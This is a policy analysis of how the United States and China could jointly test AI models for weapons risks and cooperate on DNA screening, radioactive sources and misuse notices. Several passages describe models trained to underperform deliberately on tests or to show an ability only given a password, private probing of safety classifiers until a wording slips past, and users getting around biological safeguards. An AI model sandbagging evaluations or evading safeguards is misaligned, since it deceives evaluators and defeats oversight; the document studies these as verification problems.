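China has published more of its framework but has less official testing. A national standards committee issued version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. It covers misuse of AI for CBRN weapons and introduces a system for grading risks, and Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier AI risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory had published its own risk framework with Concordia AI that July. The laboratory also tested 18 models and sorted them into green, yellow and red zones. It put none in red, but it could not rule out that most belonged in yellow for biological and chemical risks. American companies gave much the same reason for tightening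 their safeguards that year.

American and Chinese tests probably rely on different kinds of knowledge. American evaluators can draw on the weapons laboratories. Asia Society finds no sign that Chinese technical institutes have similar links with China's security agencies, which they would need to test models under classified conditions. According to Lee and Hedlin, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online services, has recently required safety tests, but China has no central testing agency like CAISSI. If Chinese tests rely mostly on open science, the United States would have more to lose by sharing test questions, and China would have less reason to trust American results it could not check.

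### Five designs for testing

Rivals could cooperate on testing to very different degrees. The table starts with the least demanding design.

| Design | What the two sides share | What each side learns | How a side could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common terms and risk levels | Definitions and grades | What the other considers dangerous | Accept the terms, then grade its own models leniently |
| Parallel assessment | Results for the same open-weight models | Whether separate secret tests agree | Report false results |
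| Harmless substitute tasks | The tasks and the scores | How good models are at related skills | Train models to fail the tasks |
| Trusted third party | Tests or models, with the third party only | The third party's findings | Supply a weak test, or spy on the third party |
| Sealed computing environment | Encrypted models and tests, inside one machine | An agreed yes-or-no answer | Substitute another model, or tamper with the machine |

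War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* points out that the dialogue and incident channel Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 have no means of verification or enforcement. Bessent hopes for an exchange of good testing practice, which would fit the first row of the table.

Rival states can agree on terms without using a real model. Officials could describe imaginary models, such as one that helps a science undergraduate with laboratory work but adds nothing to what an expert can do, and each side could say how it would grade them. This would show, for instance, whether both sides consider a model more dangerous when anyone can download it. Bucknall and colleagues think protocols are easier to agree on if they specify outcomes and leave the methods to each country. They also warn that governments and companies sometimes use international standards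 to favour their own industries, and give an example involving China, but they regard such abuse as the exception.

### Parallel assessment

In a parallel assessment, each state runs its own tests with its own secrets, and the two exchange only agreed results. Open-weight models suit this well because neither side needs the other's permission to test them. Closed models are much harder to assess this way. In June 2026 Washington used export controls to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a month later it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping Chinese access to American models off the agenda entirely. It also favours "parallel" action, a term taken from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which neither side makes its own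 safety work depend on what the other does.

The two sides would first agree on a list of models and check that they had downloaded identical files. They could do this by comparing hashes, which are short strings computed from a file that change if any part of the file changes. Each side would then retrain the models to stop refusing dangerous requests, since an attacker could do the same, and test them in secret.

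Hashes can also prevent either side from copying the other's answers. Each side adds a long random number to its list of results and sends the hash of the whole. Once both hashes have arrived, the two sides exchange their lists and random numbers, and each checks that the other's list and number together produce the hash it received earlier. Without the random number, a computer could hash every possible list in seconds and find the one that matched, because 20 yes-or-no answers allow only about a million lists (2 to the power of 20).

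Either government can test these models alone, and Western researchers have already examined Chinese ones. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, a risk evaluation found that Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models do. Exchanging results could still help, because Beijing would probably take a warning about a Chinese model more seriously if its own scientists had reached the same conclusion. Asia Society notes that CAISI's expertise ties it to "sometimes politicized" American assessments of Chinese companies.

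A government could protect its own industry by reporting its companies' models as safe. If the two governments disagreed only about Chinese models, that would suggest bias without showing which side was biased. Including models from other countries, such as France, would help a little, because neither government would have the same reason to lie about those. The two governments would also have to keep the results to themselves, since terrorists could use a public list of dangerous models to choose which ones to download.

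### Measuring an explosion together

The United States and the Soviet Union once compared secret measurements in a similar way. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve it for years, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. The Soviets preferred to estimate an explosion's size from its seismic waves, while the Americans wanted to bury a cable beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was.

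In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods on the same explosions. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The two governments then negotiated detailed rules for measurement, and the treaty came into force in December 1990. A cable so close to a bomb could have picked up electrical signals that revealed something about the bomb's design, so the rules let the host install equipment to block those signals.

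Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of rivals working together on verification. It suggests that governments that distrust each other's methods can make progress by applying both to the same object. But both sides measured the explosion's energy in kilotons, and no comparable unit exists for how much an AI model helps an amateur. The timing also helped, since President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles the previous December.

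### An example with 20 models

In a hypothetical parallel assessment, the United States and China each test the same 20 open-weight models and report only whether each model is above or below a danger threshold. Each country puts 8 models above the threshold, and 6 of the 8 are the same for both.

| | China: above | China: below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States: above** | 6 | 2 | 8 |
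| **United States: below** | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| **Total** | 8 | 12 | 20 |

They agree on 6 + 10 = 16 models, or 80%. Some of that agreement could be luck. If each side had picked its 8 models at random, both would say "above" for a given model with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and both would say "below" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. They would therefore agree 52% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, measures how far two judges get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

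κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers often call 0.58 moderate agreement. With only 20 models, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the true level of agreement could be anywhere from poor to excellent. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation, because two random choices of 8 models from 20 would have 6 or more in common only about 1.5% of the time.

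The four disagreements also show that the two sides rank some models' danger differently. If they ranked the models in the same order and differed only in how strict they were, the stricter side's list would include every model on the other's list plus some extra ones. Here the lists are equally long but not the same. The two sides' tests may measure different skills, or chance may have affected the results for models close to the threshold. Specialists could look into this without exchanging test questions, for example by telling each other whether the four models had done badly in biology or in chemistry.

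Kappa also depends on which models are on the list. If the two sides added 20 old, weak models that both rated below the threshold, they would agree on 36 of 40, or 90%. Chance agreement would rise to 68% and kappa to about 0.69, although neither side's tests had improved. A government that wanted to announce a success could therefore fill the list with easy cases. To learn more, the two sides would need to choose models likely to fall near the threshold.

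High agreement would not prove that either side was right. Both might use questions based on the same published virology test, and some of their agreement could come from that overlap. Both might also wrongly assume that a model that answers well would help an amateur in a laboratory, which only trials like Active Site's can check. The answers also do not show where either side set its threshold or how likely an attack is.

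Twenty yes-or-no answers reveal little about a secret test, but many rounds could reveal much more. A rival that could submit its own models might take one that scored above the threshold, remove the model's knowledge of one topic and submit it again. If the answer changed to "below", the rival would know that the topic mattered. It could also find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, which would take ten answers for about a thousand levels. The two sides should therefore use only models that are already public and limit how often they repeat the exercise.

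### Harmless substitutes

Rivals could also protect secrets by replacing dangerous questions with harmless ones that require similar skills. For example, a model might have to work out from a student's notes why an experiment with baker's yeast failed. The two sides could write such tasks together, publish them and compare full scores instead of single yes-or-no answers.

The harmless published tasks would be useful only if models that did well on them also tended to do well on the secret tests. Each government could check this privately by giving the same models both kinds of test and reporting only how closely the scores matched. But the more closely they matched, the more useful the harmless tasks would be to someone training a model for harm. A developer could also train a model to fail the published tasks while keeping its dangerous abilities.

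NNSA and Anthropic used a related method to build a classifier that identifies worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy low enough for Anthropic's staff to read. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts based on examples from NNSA, ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results to check. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones.

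Those figures probably overstate how well the classifier would work in daily use. Overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. In real use almost all conversations are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms. When Anthropic began using the classifier, it wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. The company needed a second system, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, to recognise these discussions as harmless.

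The partnership shows that two organisations can check each other's work without exchanging secrets. But they were testing a safeguard, not measuring what a model could do. They were also in the same country, where the law punishes leaks and NNSA could decide who saw its list of warning signs. It may not be safe to give China such a list.

### A third party

China and the United States could also each give their test questions to a neutral institute, which would run the tests and report only its findings. This would allow much better comparisons than exchanging yes-or-no answers, because the institute's staff could see why the two sets of tests gave different results.

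It would be hard to find such an institute. Britain has the money and experience, but it is an American ally. China was not among the initial members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in November 2024. Singapore may be the most plausible host, because it has good relations with both the United States and China, and a foundation there built one of the two software tools that the network used in its first joint tests. But any institute that held both countries' hardest questions about weapons would be an obvious target for other countries' spies. Both countries would also have to trust the host government with knowledge it might not already have.

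It would be safer for a third party just to collect each side's 20 answers and announce only which models both had put above the threshold. In the example, each government would see the 6 shared models. The United States could work out that China had put the other 2 models on the US list below the threshold, but it would not learn which 2 further models China had flagged. Cryptographers have developed methods that let two parties do this kind of calculation without a third party, so they might not need the institute. These methods protect the answers, but they cannot make either side report honestly.

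### Sealed machines

The closest nuclear precedent for testing a secret object is the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began in 1996. The two countries wanted the agency's inspectors to confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons was not going into new ones. But the shape and composition of the plutonium parts were still secret, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other countries build weapons. The inspectors came from many countries, so they could not be allowed to see the measurements.

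Engineers solved this with an information barrier, which gives an inspector an agreed yes-or-no answer while hiding the secret data. Workers put a closed container into a shielded chamber, where detectors measured its radiation. A computer with no outside connection checked whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The inspector saw only green or red lights. The equipment switched off if anyone opened it during a measurement.

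The host had to be sure that the machine did not leak secrets, and the inspector had to be sure that a green light was accurate, but whoever had last handled the equipment could have altered it. Random selection is one remedy. Suppose the host builds ten identical machines, and the inspector picks one to use and three others to take apart. If the host rigged one machine, it would succeed only if the inspector used that one, which has a 10% chance. Rigging more machines makes the inspector more likely to use a rigged one, but also more likely to find one among the three. The host would do best by rigging two, which would succeed only about 13% of the time.

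The three parties ended their work in 2002 with most of the engineering done, but they never used the system on real stocks. By then the two governments had largely lost interest. A technical solution to the secrecy problem may be necessary for joint testing, but it is not enough by itself.

An AI version would use a sealed computer with no network connection. The model's owner would load the model in encrypted form, and the other country would load encrypted tests. The computer would decrypt both internally, run the tests, report "above" or "below" and then erase everything. Some processors can already keep data encrypted in memory and produce a signed statement of which program they are running. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such an environment can keep test questions private. They also recommend research on verifiable audits, whose results outsiders can confirm.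 If all this worked, the two governments could assess closed models together, which parallel assessment has to leave out.

The two sides would find it hard to agree on a computer for the tests. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so Chinese officials might suspect that the chips contain a hidden way to read their tests. American developers would also be reluctant to load their most valuable models onto a Chinese machine. Taking apart randomly chosen machines would help less than it did with radiation detectors, because a small alteration is very hard to find among a modern chip's billions of transistors.

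A developer can also train a model to do badly on tests on purpose, whereas plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it. Researchers have built models that show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. With an open-weight model, testers can often recover a hidden ability by training the model further on related tasks. If the model were in a sealed machine, they could do this only with the owner's permission and without seeing the answers.

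That is a serious limitation, because good elicitation depends on people reading an answer, noticing something promising and trying again. A sealed machine is best at running fixed questions that a computer can mark, and scores on those questions are weak evidence of success in a laboratory.

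## What could rivals do together to reduce the risk?

Rival governments can make an AI model harder to misuse even if they disagree about how dangerous it is. They can exchange ideas on safeguards, hold back the riskiest releases, protect the materials an attacker would need and warn each other of plots. Protecting materials is especially useful because it works whichever model the attacker has.

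### Nuclear locks and nuclear filters

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. It also shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union. According to Bucknall and colleagues, sharing them was possible because both countries saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

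It is hard to tell how much this openness achieved, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep nuclear weapons away from disobedient officers. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that earlier contact between American and Soviet specialists helped, and that its absence hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch.

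The locks were safe to describe because each country set its own codes, and someone who knew exactly how a lock worked still could not open it without the code. An AI classifier has no such code, so its security depends on keeping secret what it screens for. Anyone with a copy can test it in private until they find wording it misses. If it catches 95% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. On a company's own service, staff could close the account after a few blocked requests, but nobody would notice attempts on a private copy.

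Rivals can therefore share the method for building a classifier more safely than the classifier itself. None of the steps Anthropic and NNSA took to build their nuclear classifier, from drawing up the warning signs to checking the results on artificial prompts, is a weapons secret. Chinese nuclear specialists could follow the same steps with a Chinese developer and write their own list of warning signs. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by four American companies, so a description suitable for other companies may already exist.

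The classifier has been tested on artificial prompts and in one small test in real use, where it flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. If China built a similar filter, American officials could send agreed prompts to Chinese chatbots and count how many the chatbots blocked. Both sides would have to be willing to reveal the prompts, so the exercise would show that a filter existed but not how well it handled difficult cases.

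RAND's main worry about sharing safeguards is that many also make AI more capable or useful. Training a model on human ratings, for example, can teach it to refuse dangerous requests or to follow Communist Party ideology. A more reliable model is also easier to use in weapons. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these techniques anyway, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter.

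This worry applies less to a narrow filter. A classifier that blocks questions about nuclear weapons does not make the underlying model more capable, and it is unlikely to persuade military commanders to trust that model in battle. The same method could help a government censor political speech, but China already has extensive experience with censorship.

### Testing before an open release

Classifiers do not protect open-weight models, so the last chance to control such a model is before its release. Under a shared testing rule, a developer would retrain a copy of its model to stop refusing requests, as an attacker might, and then measure how much help the copy gave. If the result exceeded an agreed threshold, the developer would keep the weights private, though it could still sell access to the model on its own computers.

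OpenAI did something similar in 2025 before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. It trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, found it weaker than the company's best closed model at the time, and concluded that the release would add little to what existing open models could do. This shows such a test is practical. But OpenAI judged the result itself, and a company under commercial pressure might be more lenient.

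Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models trained this way did poorly on questions about the omitted biology and were hard to retrain on it. But the models were small, and they could still use the omitted information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

Neither the United States nor China appears to require a common CBRN test before an open release. The American review of up to 30 days is voluntary and mainly concerns hacking, according to Asia Society. China's internet regulator has more power. It requires security assessments from developers of large language models and uses a filing system to decide which AI services may open to the public. But these rules were designed for services within China, and it is less clear whether they could stop a company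 from posting a model online for anyone to download.

A common threshold would also burden China more than the United States, because Chinese companies rely more on open releases, and Beijing might see it as another attempt at containment.

To reduce the burden of restrictions, the two governments could compare each new model with the best open model already available and restrict it only if it added to the danger. This seems fair, since holding back a model that helps an attacker no more than a free one would achieve nothing. But if the rule allowed each release to score 2 points higher than the last on some scale of dangerous ability, ten releases could add 20 points without anyone breaking it. The governments would therefore also need a fixed upper limit.

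Rivals could also start with specialised biology models, the example the INHR/CNAS group chose. Chinese companies' business probably depends much less on these models than on general chatbots.

Each side could easily check a released open-weight model by downloading and testing it. It would then be too late to withdraw the model, but a company planning further releases would still have a reason to avoid being caught. Goldsmith proposes that American intelligence agencies watch open-source communities for dangerous biology projects, and does not rule out exchanging findings with China.

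### Screening DNA orders

Someone who designs a virus on a computer still needs physical genetic material, which laboratories commonly order from specialist companies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how these companies screen orders by comparing each one with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking whether the customer looks suspicious. The company then fills, delays or rejects the order. Most of the cost of screening falls on these companies, so neither the US nor China has to slow its AI industry.

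According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government first published voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010. It later made screening a condition of federal funding, but a 2025 executive order reversed this and left the future of screening uncertain.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a national policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. It requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must check both the customer and the sequence, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology will write the standards and tests.

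The policy does not cover buyers without federal funding, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close that gap. A bill introduced in January 2026 by Senator Tom Cotton would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis companies, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, as did leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

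About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis companies are in China, according to ChinaTalk. China's biosecurity law requires buyers to register purchases of certain controlled equipment and biological agents, and bars private individuals from owning them. The law gives Beijing a legal basis for controls, but it is unclear whether any national rule requires Chinese companies to screen DNA orders. In February 2026 NTI and CACDA were still calling on governments to pursue mandatory screening, which suggests China did not yet have a complete system.

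*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, which are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers and for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those would catch a particular order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would be stopped 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), but a buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid being stopped by ordering from one of them.

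For this reason, Joshua and colleagues also want to keep attackers uncertain about which companies might let an order through. The new American policy makes this harder, because federally funded researchers must be able to find out which suppliers have certificates. Some uncertainty would remain, since a company without a certificate may still screen. The United States and China could exchange the names of companies that do not screen at all, but they would have to keep the list secret.

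Past tests suggest that the 90% target is ambitious. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had filled their disguised orders for fragments of a dangerous virus. AI can also design sequences that current screening software may not recognise. A team led by Microsoft researchers demonstrated this weakness in 2025 and worked with the software's makers to correct it. The updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Screening software therefore needs regular updates, and China and the United States would both benefit from telling each other's software makers about new weaknesses.

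Each government could check screening in the other country without seeing any customer's order. A neutral organisation could place test orders in both countries, with both governments' permission, and report how many companies stopped them. The first tests could use harmless sequences that companies had agreed to treat as dangerous. These would show whether a company screened at all, and harder tests could follow.

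If only American companies screen orders for synthetic nucleic acids, an attacker can order from a company elsewhere. Hopkins (2026) thinks the American market could help solve this problem without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would adopt screening in order to sell to the United States (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on similar measures. But access to the American market is no incentive for a Chinese company that sells only in China, or for one that American restrictions shut out. Beijing would have to regulate those companies.

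Even under the best agreement, screening cannot stop someone who takes a microbe from nature or steals one from a laboratory, and it does nothing about chemical weapons.

### Guarding radioactive sources

Hospitals treat cancer with strong radioactive sources, and factories use them to sterilise equipment. These sources can do great harm even without a terrorist attack. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a source from an abandoned clinic and opened it. Four people died, and about 250 were contaminated.

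Governments can protect radioactive sources by keeping a register of them, guarding the strongest and collecting those that nobody uses. They can also replace some sources. Blood banks, for example, can use X-ray machines instead of caesium, which leaves no radioactive material to steal. An international code of conduct from 2003 covers most of this work, but it is not legally binding.

The United States and China have cooperated on nuclear security before, most visibly ahead of the Beijing Olympics. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a later programme, from 2014 to 2020, in which Stanford University and Chinese agencies studied how to improve security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. Official work has since stalled. But according to NTI, experts from both countries met in July 2026 at the nuclear security centre the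 two governments opened near Beijing ten years earlier.

A register of strong radioactive sources would be useful to thieves, so the two governments could exchange training, equipment and national totals but no addresses. Each could then invite the other to visit a few sites. Such visits would be a weaker check than full inspection, but the aim would be to help a willing partner, so there would be less need to detect cheating.

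For reducing AI-related risk, radioactive sources are a less urgent subject than DNA because a radiological weapon requires little of the knowledge that AI supplies. The case for including them is that the two countries already know how to work together on them and can do so without discussing any AI model.

### Warning the other side

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 still has no public rules. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason for a notice would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. For this to work, both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents to them, then agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff to the task. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to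 focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

These proposals suit accidents better than CBRN misuse. When a hospital's computers fail, the failure is immediate and public, but someone planning a biological attack would want to stay hidden until it was too late to stop the disease, so a notice sent only after serious harm would have little value. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, treats deliberate attacks and research accidents as separate categories, and the two probably need separate thresholds for notification.

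The International Health Regulations offer one template for deciding when to report AI misuse. A country must notify the World Health Organization of an outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. For AI misuse, the criteria could be that a model gave real help, the user had taken a physical step such as ordering material, the danger could reach the other country, and the other country's models had the same weakness.

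A physical step should count heavily because a flagged conversation alone is weak evidence that someone is preparing an attack. Suppose people have a million conversations about biology with a company's models in a year, and ten of these involve someone preparing an attack. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag nine or ten real cases and about 10,000 harmless ones. About one flag in a thousand would be real, so sending a notice for each would overwhelm the other government with false alarms.

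Suppose the company looks for a second sign, such as a DNA supplier having refused an order from the same person. If half of the real plotters show this sign but only one in a thousand of the wrongly flagged users do, about 5 real cases and 10 false ones remain, so one notice in three would concern a real plot. These numbers are invented, and the stricter rule would miss half of the plots the classifier had caught. But the example illustrates how AI companies and DNA suppliers could tell real plots from false alarms much better together than either could alone, provided the law let them compare records.

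A case from September 2026 shows how hard it would be to set a threshold for notifying another government about a suspicious user. Anthropic reported that some users had got around its biological safeguards, including its regional blocks. The Congressional Research Service notes that these users were working scientists and that Anthropic did not claim they intended harm. Notifying their government would alarm it needlessly if they were only doing their jobs. If one of them did intend harm, a notice could prevent an attack, or it could tip off the suspect if that government was involved.

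A first notice could briefly state the type of weapon, the AI model used and whether anyone could download it, how far the person had got, where the danger might appear, and what the sender wanted the other side to do. It should leave out the prompts that worked and any technical answers, because these would help the next attacker. The sender could withhold names until police in both countries were involved.

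Companies already have some duty to report incidents to their own authorities. RAND found in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, and suggested that the United States could learn from China's experience. California's law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and sooner if lives are in immediate danger. But that office does not conduct foreign policy, and there is no general federal duty to pass such reports to Washington.

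Even a government that knew of a plot might not warn its rival. A warning could expose the spy who reported the plot, or alert suspects the police were still watching. It could also embarrass one of the country's companies, or show the rival that a particular model was easy to misuse. The Soviet Union told other countries nothing about the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986 until Swedish workers detected the fallout two days later. Governments then agreed on a convention requiring prompt notice of such accidents, but other countries can detect fallout even if nobody reports it, and a failed plot may leave nothing for them to detect.

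Governments do sometimes share such information when the danger is great enough, as Moscow did about the South African test site in 1977. They would probably do so more often if the sender did not have to explain how it learned of the plot, and if the recipient promised not to publish the notice or use it in an accusation. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information.

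### Which measures are easiest?

The table ranks the five measures from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest). The ranks are judgements based on how each measure works, because rivals have not yet tried most of them for AI.

| Measure | Cost | Secrecy needed | Checking | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | 3: moderate, mostly for DNA companies | 1: low, except for which companies do not screen | 1: test orders | Many |
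| Sharing methods for building safeguards | 1: very low | 3: each side keeps its own list of warning signs | 3: agreed prompts show only that a filter exists | Two to begin with |
| Securing radioactive sources | 4: guards, equipment and replacements | 2: site addresses | 4: visits to a few sites | Many |
| Common tests before open-weight release | 5: high, especially for Chinese companies | 4: test questions and results | 2: easy, but only after release | Two to begin with, then others |
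| Notices of CBRN misuse | 2: low | 5: intelligence and police work | 5: a missing notice is almost impossible to detect | Two |

Adding the three ranks puts DNA screening first with 5 points, followed by shared methods with 7, radioactive sources with 10, release tests with 11 and notices with 12. The totals don't include how much good each measure would do. Notices come last, but they are the only measure designed for a plot already under way. Release tests are expensive because they would restrict what companies can sell or give away, but that restriction is also why they could make a large difference.

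The United States and China could begin three of the five measures on their own. They make most of the leading models, so an exchange on safeguards or release tests would cover much of the field at first, and a notice involves only two governments. Even if both countries tightened their controls on DNA and radioactive sources, attackers could still buy DNA or steal a radioactive source in a third country. The two governments could reduce the DNA problem by requiring all laboratories in their countries to buy only from certified suppliers, wherever those suppliers are based. A company in a third country would then have to screen its orders or lose its American and Chinese customers.

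## How can a technical working group be built to survive a political crisis?

Rival states need specialists who know what they may say to the other side if they are to compare tests of AI models, exchange methods for building safeguards and warn each other of plots. A technical working group is a standing group of such specialists, with a narrow mandate and regular meetings. The United States and China would first have to decide who should sit on it. This is hard because in both countries the people who can test AI models work in different places from the people who can make promises for the government.

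### The expertise-authority gap

To manage the risks of frontier models, a government has to test them, judge the threat to national security, weigh the effects on industry, negotiate abroad and get decisions from its leaders. Neither the United States nor China has an agency that can do all five. If an American tester and a Chinese tester agreed that a model was dangerous, neither could promise that their government would act, and the officials senior enough to promise action could not judge the other side's results for themselves. Asia Society calls this problem the "expertise-authority gap".

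On the American side, CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government. In October 2026, it and the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally got half the questions right, and the best scored about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. But CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and cooperation with it is voluntary.

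The American nuclear weapons laboratories have tested AI models in secret and know which technical details matter, but they have no power over their release or over policy towards China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks, has the president's backing, but his staff is small and his department has not traditionally dealt with AI.

China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025. It is a network of institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a government agency. It does not test models itself, though several of its members do. American officials would find it awkward to work with one member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, because it is on a US trade blacklist. Government authority is spread across many ministries. The Cyberspace Administration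 of China can block a chatbot's public release in China, while the industry ministry influences technical standards. The foreign ministry handles international talks, but it lacks technical staff and is too junior to direct the other ministries.

Since June 2026, CAISI has moved closer to the White House but become weaker. Its director resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is standing in. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. The article puts the centre's annual allocation at $10 million, lower than the $15 million Lee and Hedlin give.

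In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, including those to biosecurity, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. An incident channel with China would need a rule like this.

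The new force could narrow the gap by giving CAISI's testers a route to the president. But it could also make cooperation harder, because Chinese specialists would be dealing with a body led by America's intelligence chief. It is also unclear whether Trump wants to cooperate. Five days after agreeing with Xi to hold an AI dialogue, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

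On 28 September China's commerce ministry announced that the AI dialogue with the United States came under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent. The ministry added that the two men had already held the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. He Lifeng sits on the Communist Party's Politburo, so he has authority that the diplomats in Geneva lacked, but his portfolio is the economy.

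Asia Society thinks the 2024 Geneva channel lapsed mainly because diplomats and White House staff ran it without institutions that had technical skill and authority over frontier models. Singer describes the American delegates as technical experts, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. That is partly consistent with Asia Society's account, since someone can know technology policy well without knowing how to test a model. But Asia Society's explanation seems too strong, because Trump's incoming team might have dropped a group of model testers just as readily.

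Each delegation still needs both senior officials and technical experts, a pairing MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. They mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and the fifth-ranking member of the party's top committee. Cai would solve the authority problem on the Chinese side, but any meeting he attended would be a political event that either government could cancel to make a point. It would be safer for someone of his rank to approve the group's mandate and stay away from its meetings.

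### How such groups end

Technical cooperation between rivals has ended or stalled in at least six ways. For each, the table gives an earlier case, a design that would make it less likely, and the drawbacks of that design.

| How the work ends | Earlier case | Design response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side suspends it in protest | Chinese suspensions over Taiwan, 2022 | Narrow mandate, no linkage, fixed meeting dates | Important subjects left out; less leverage |
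| Its legal basis lapses | US-Russian umbrella agreement, 2013 | Automatic renewal | Old terms stay in force; legislators have less say |
| A spying scandal discredits it | US-China laboratory exchanges, 1999 | Agreed rules on what members may share | Slower and less candid exchanges |
| The money stops | US limits on nuclear spending in Russia, 2014 | Each side pays its own costs from a separate budget | A small budget that opponents can easily find |
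| The people leave | Geneva channel, after 2024 | Named deputies from the permanent staff | More people with access to sensitive material |
| Nobody answers | US-China defence telephone link, 2023 | Routine test messages | A missed reply may cause needless alarm |

Fixed dates may have helped India and Pakistan to keep exchanging their lists. They also mean that an official has to propose and defend cancelling a meeting. A narrow mandate gives each government fewer reasons to object to what the group does.

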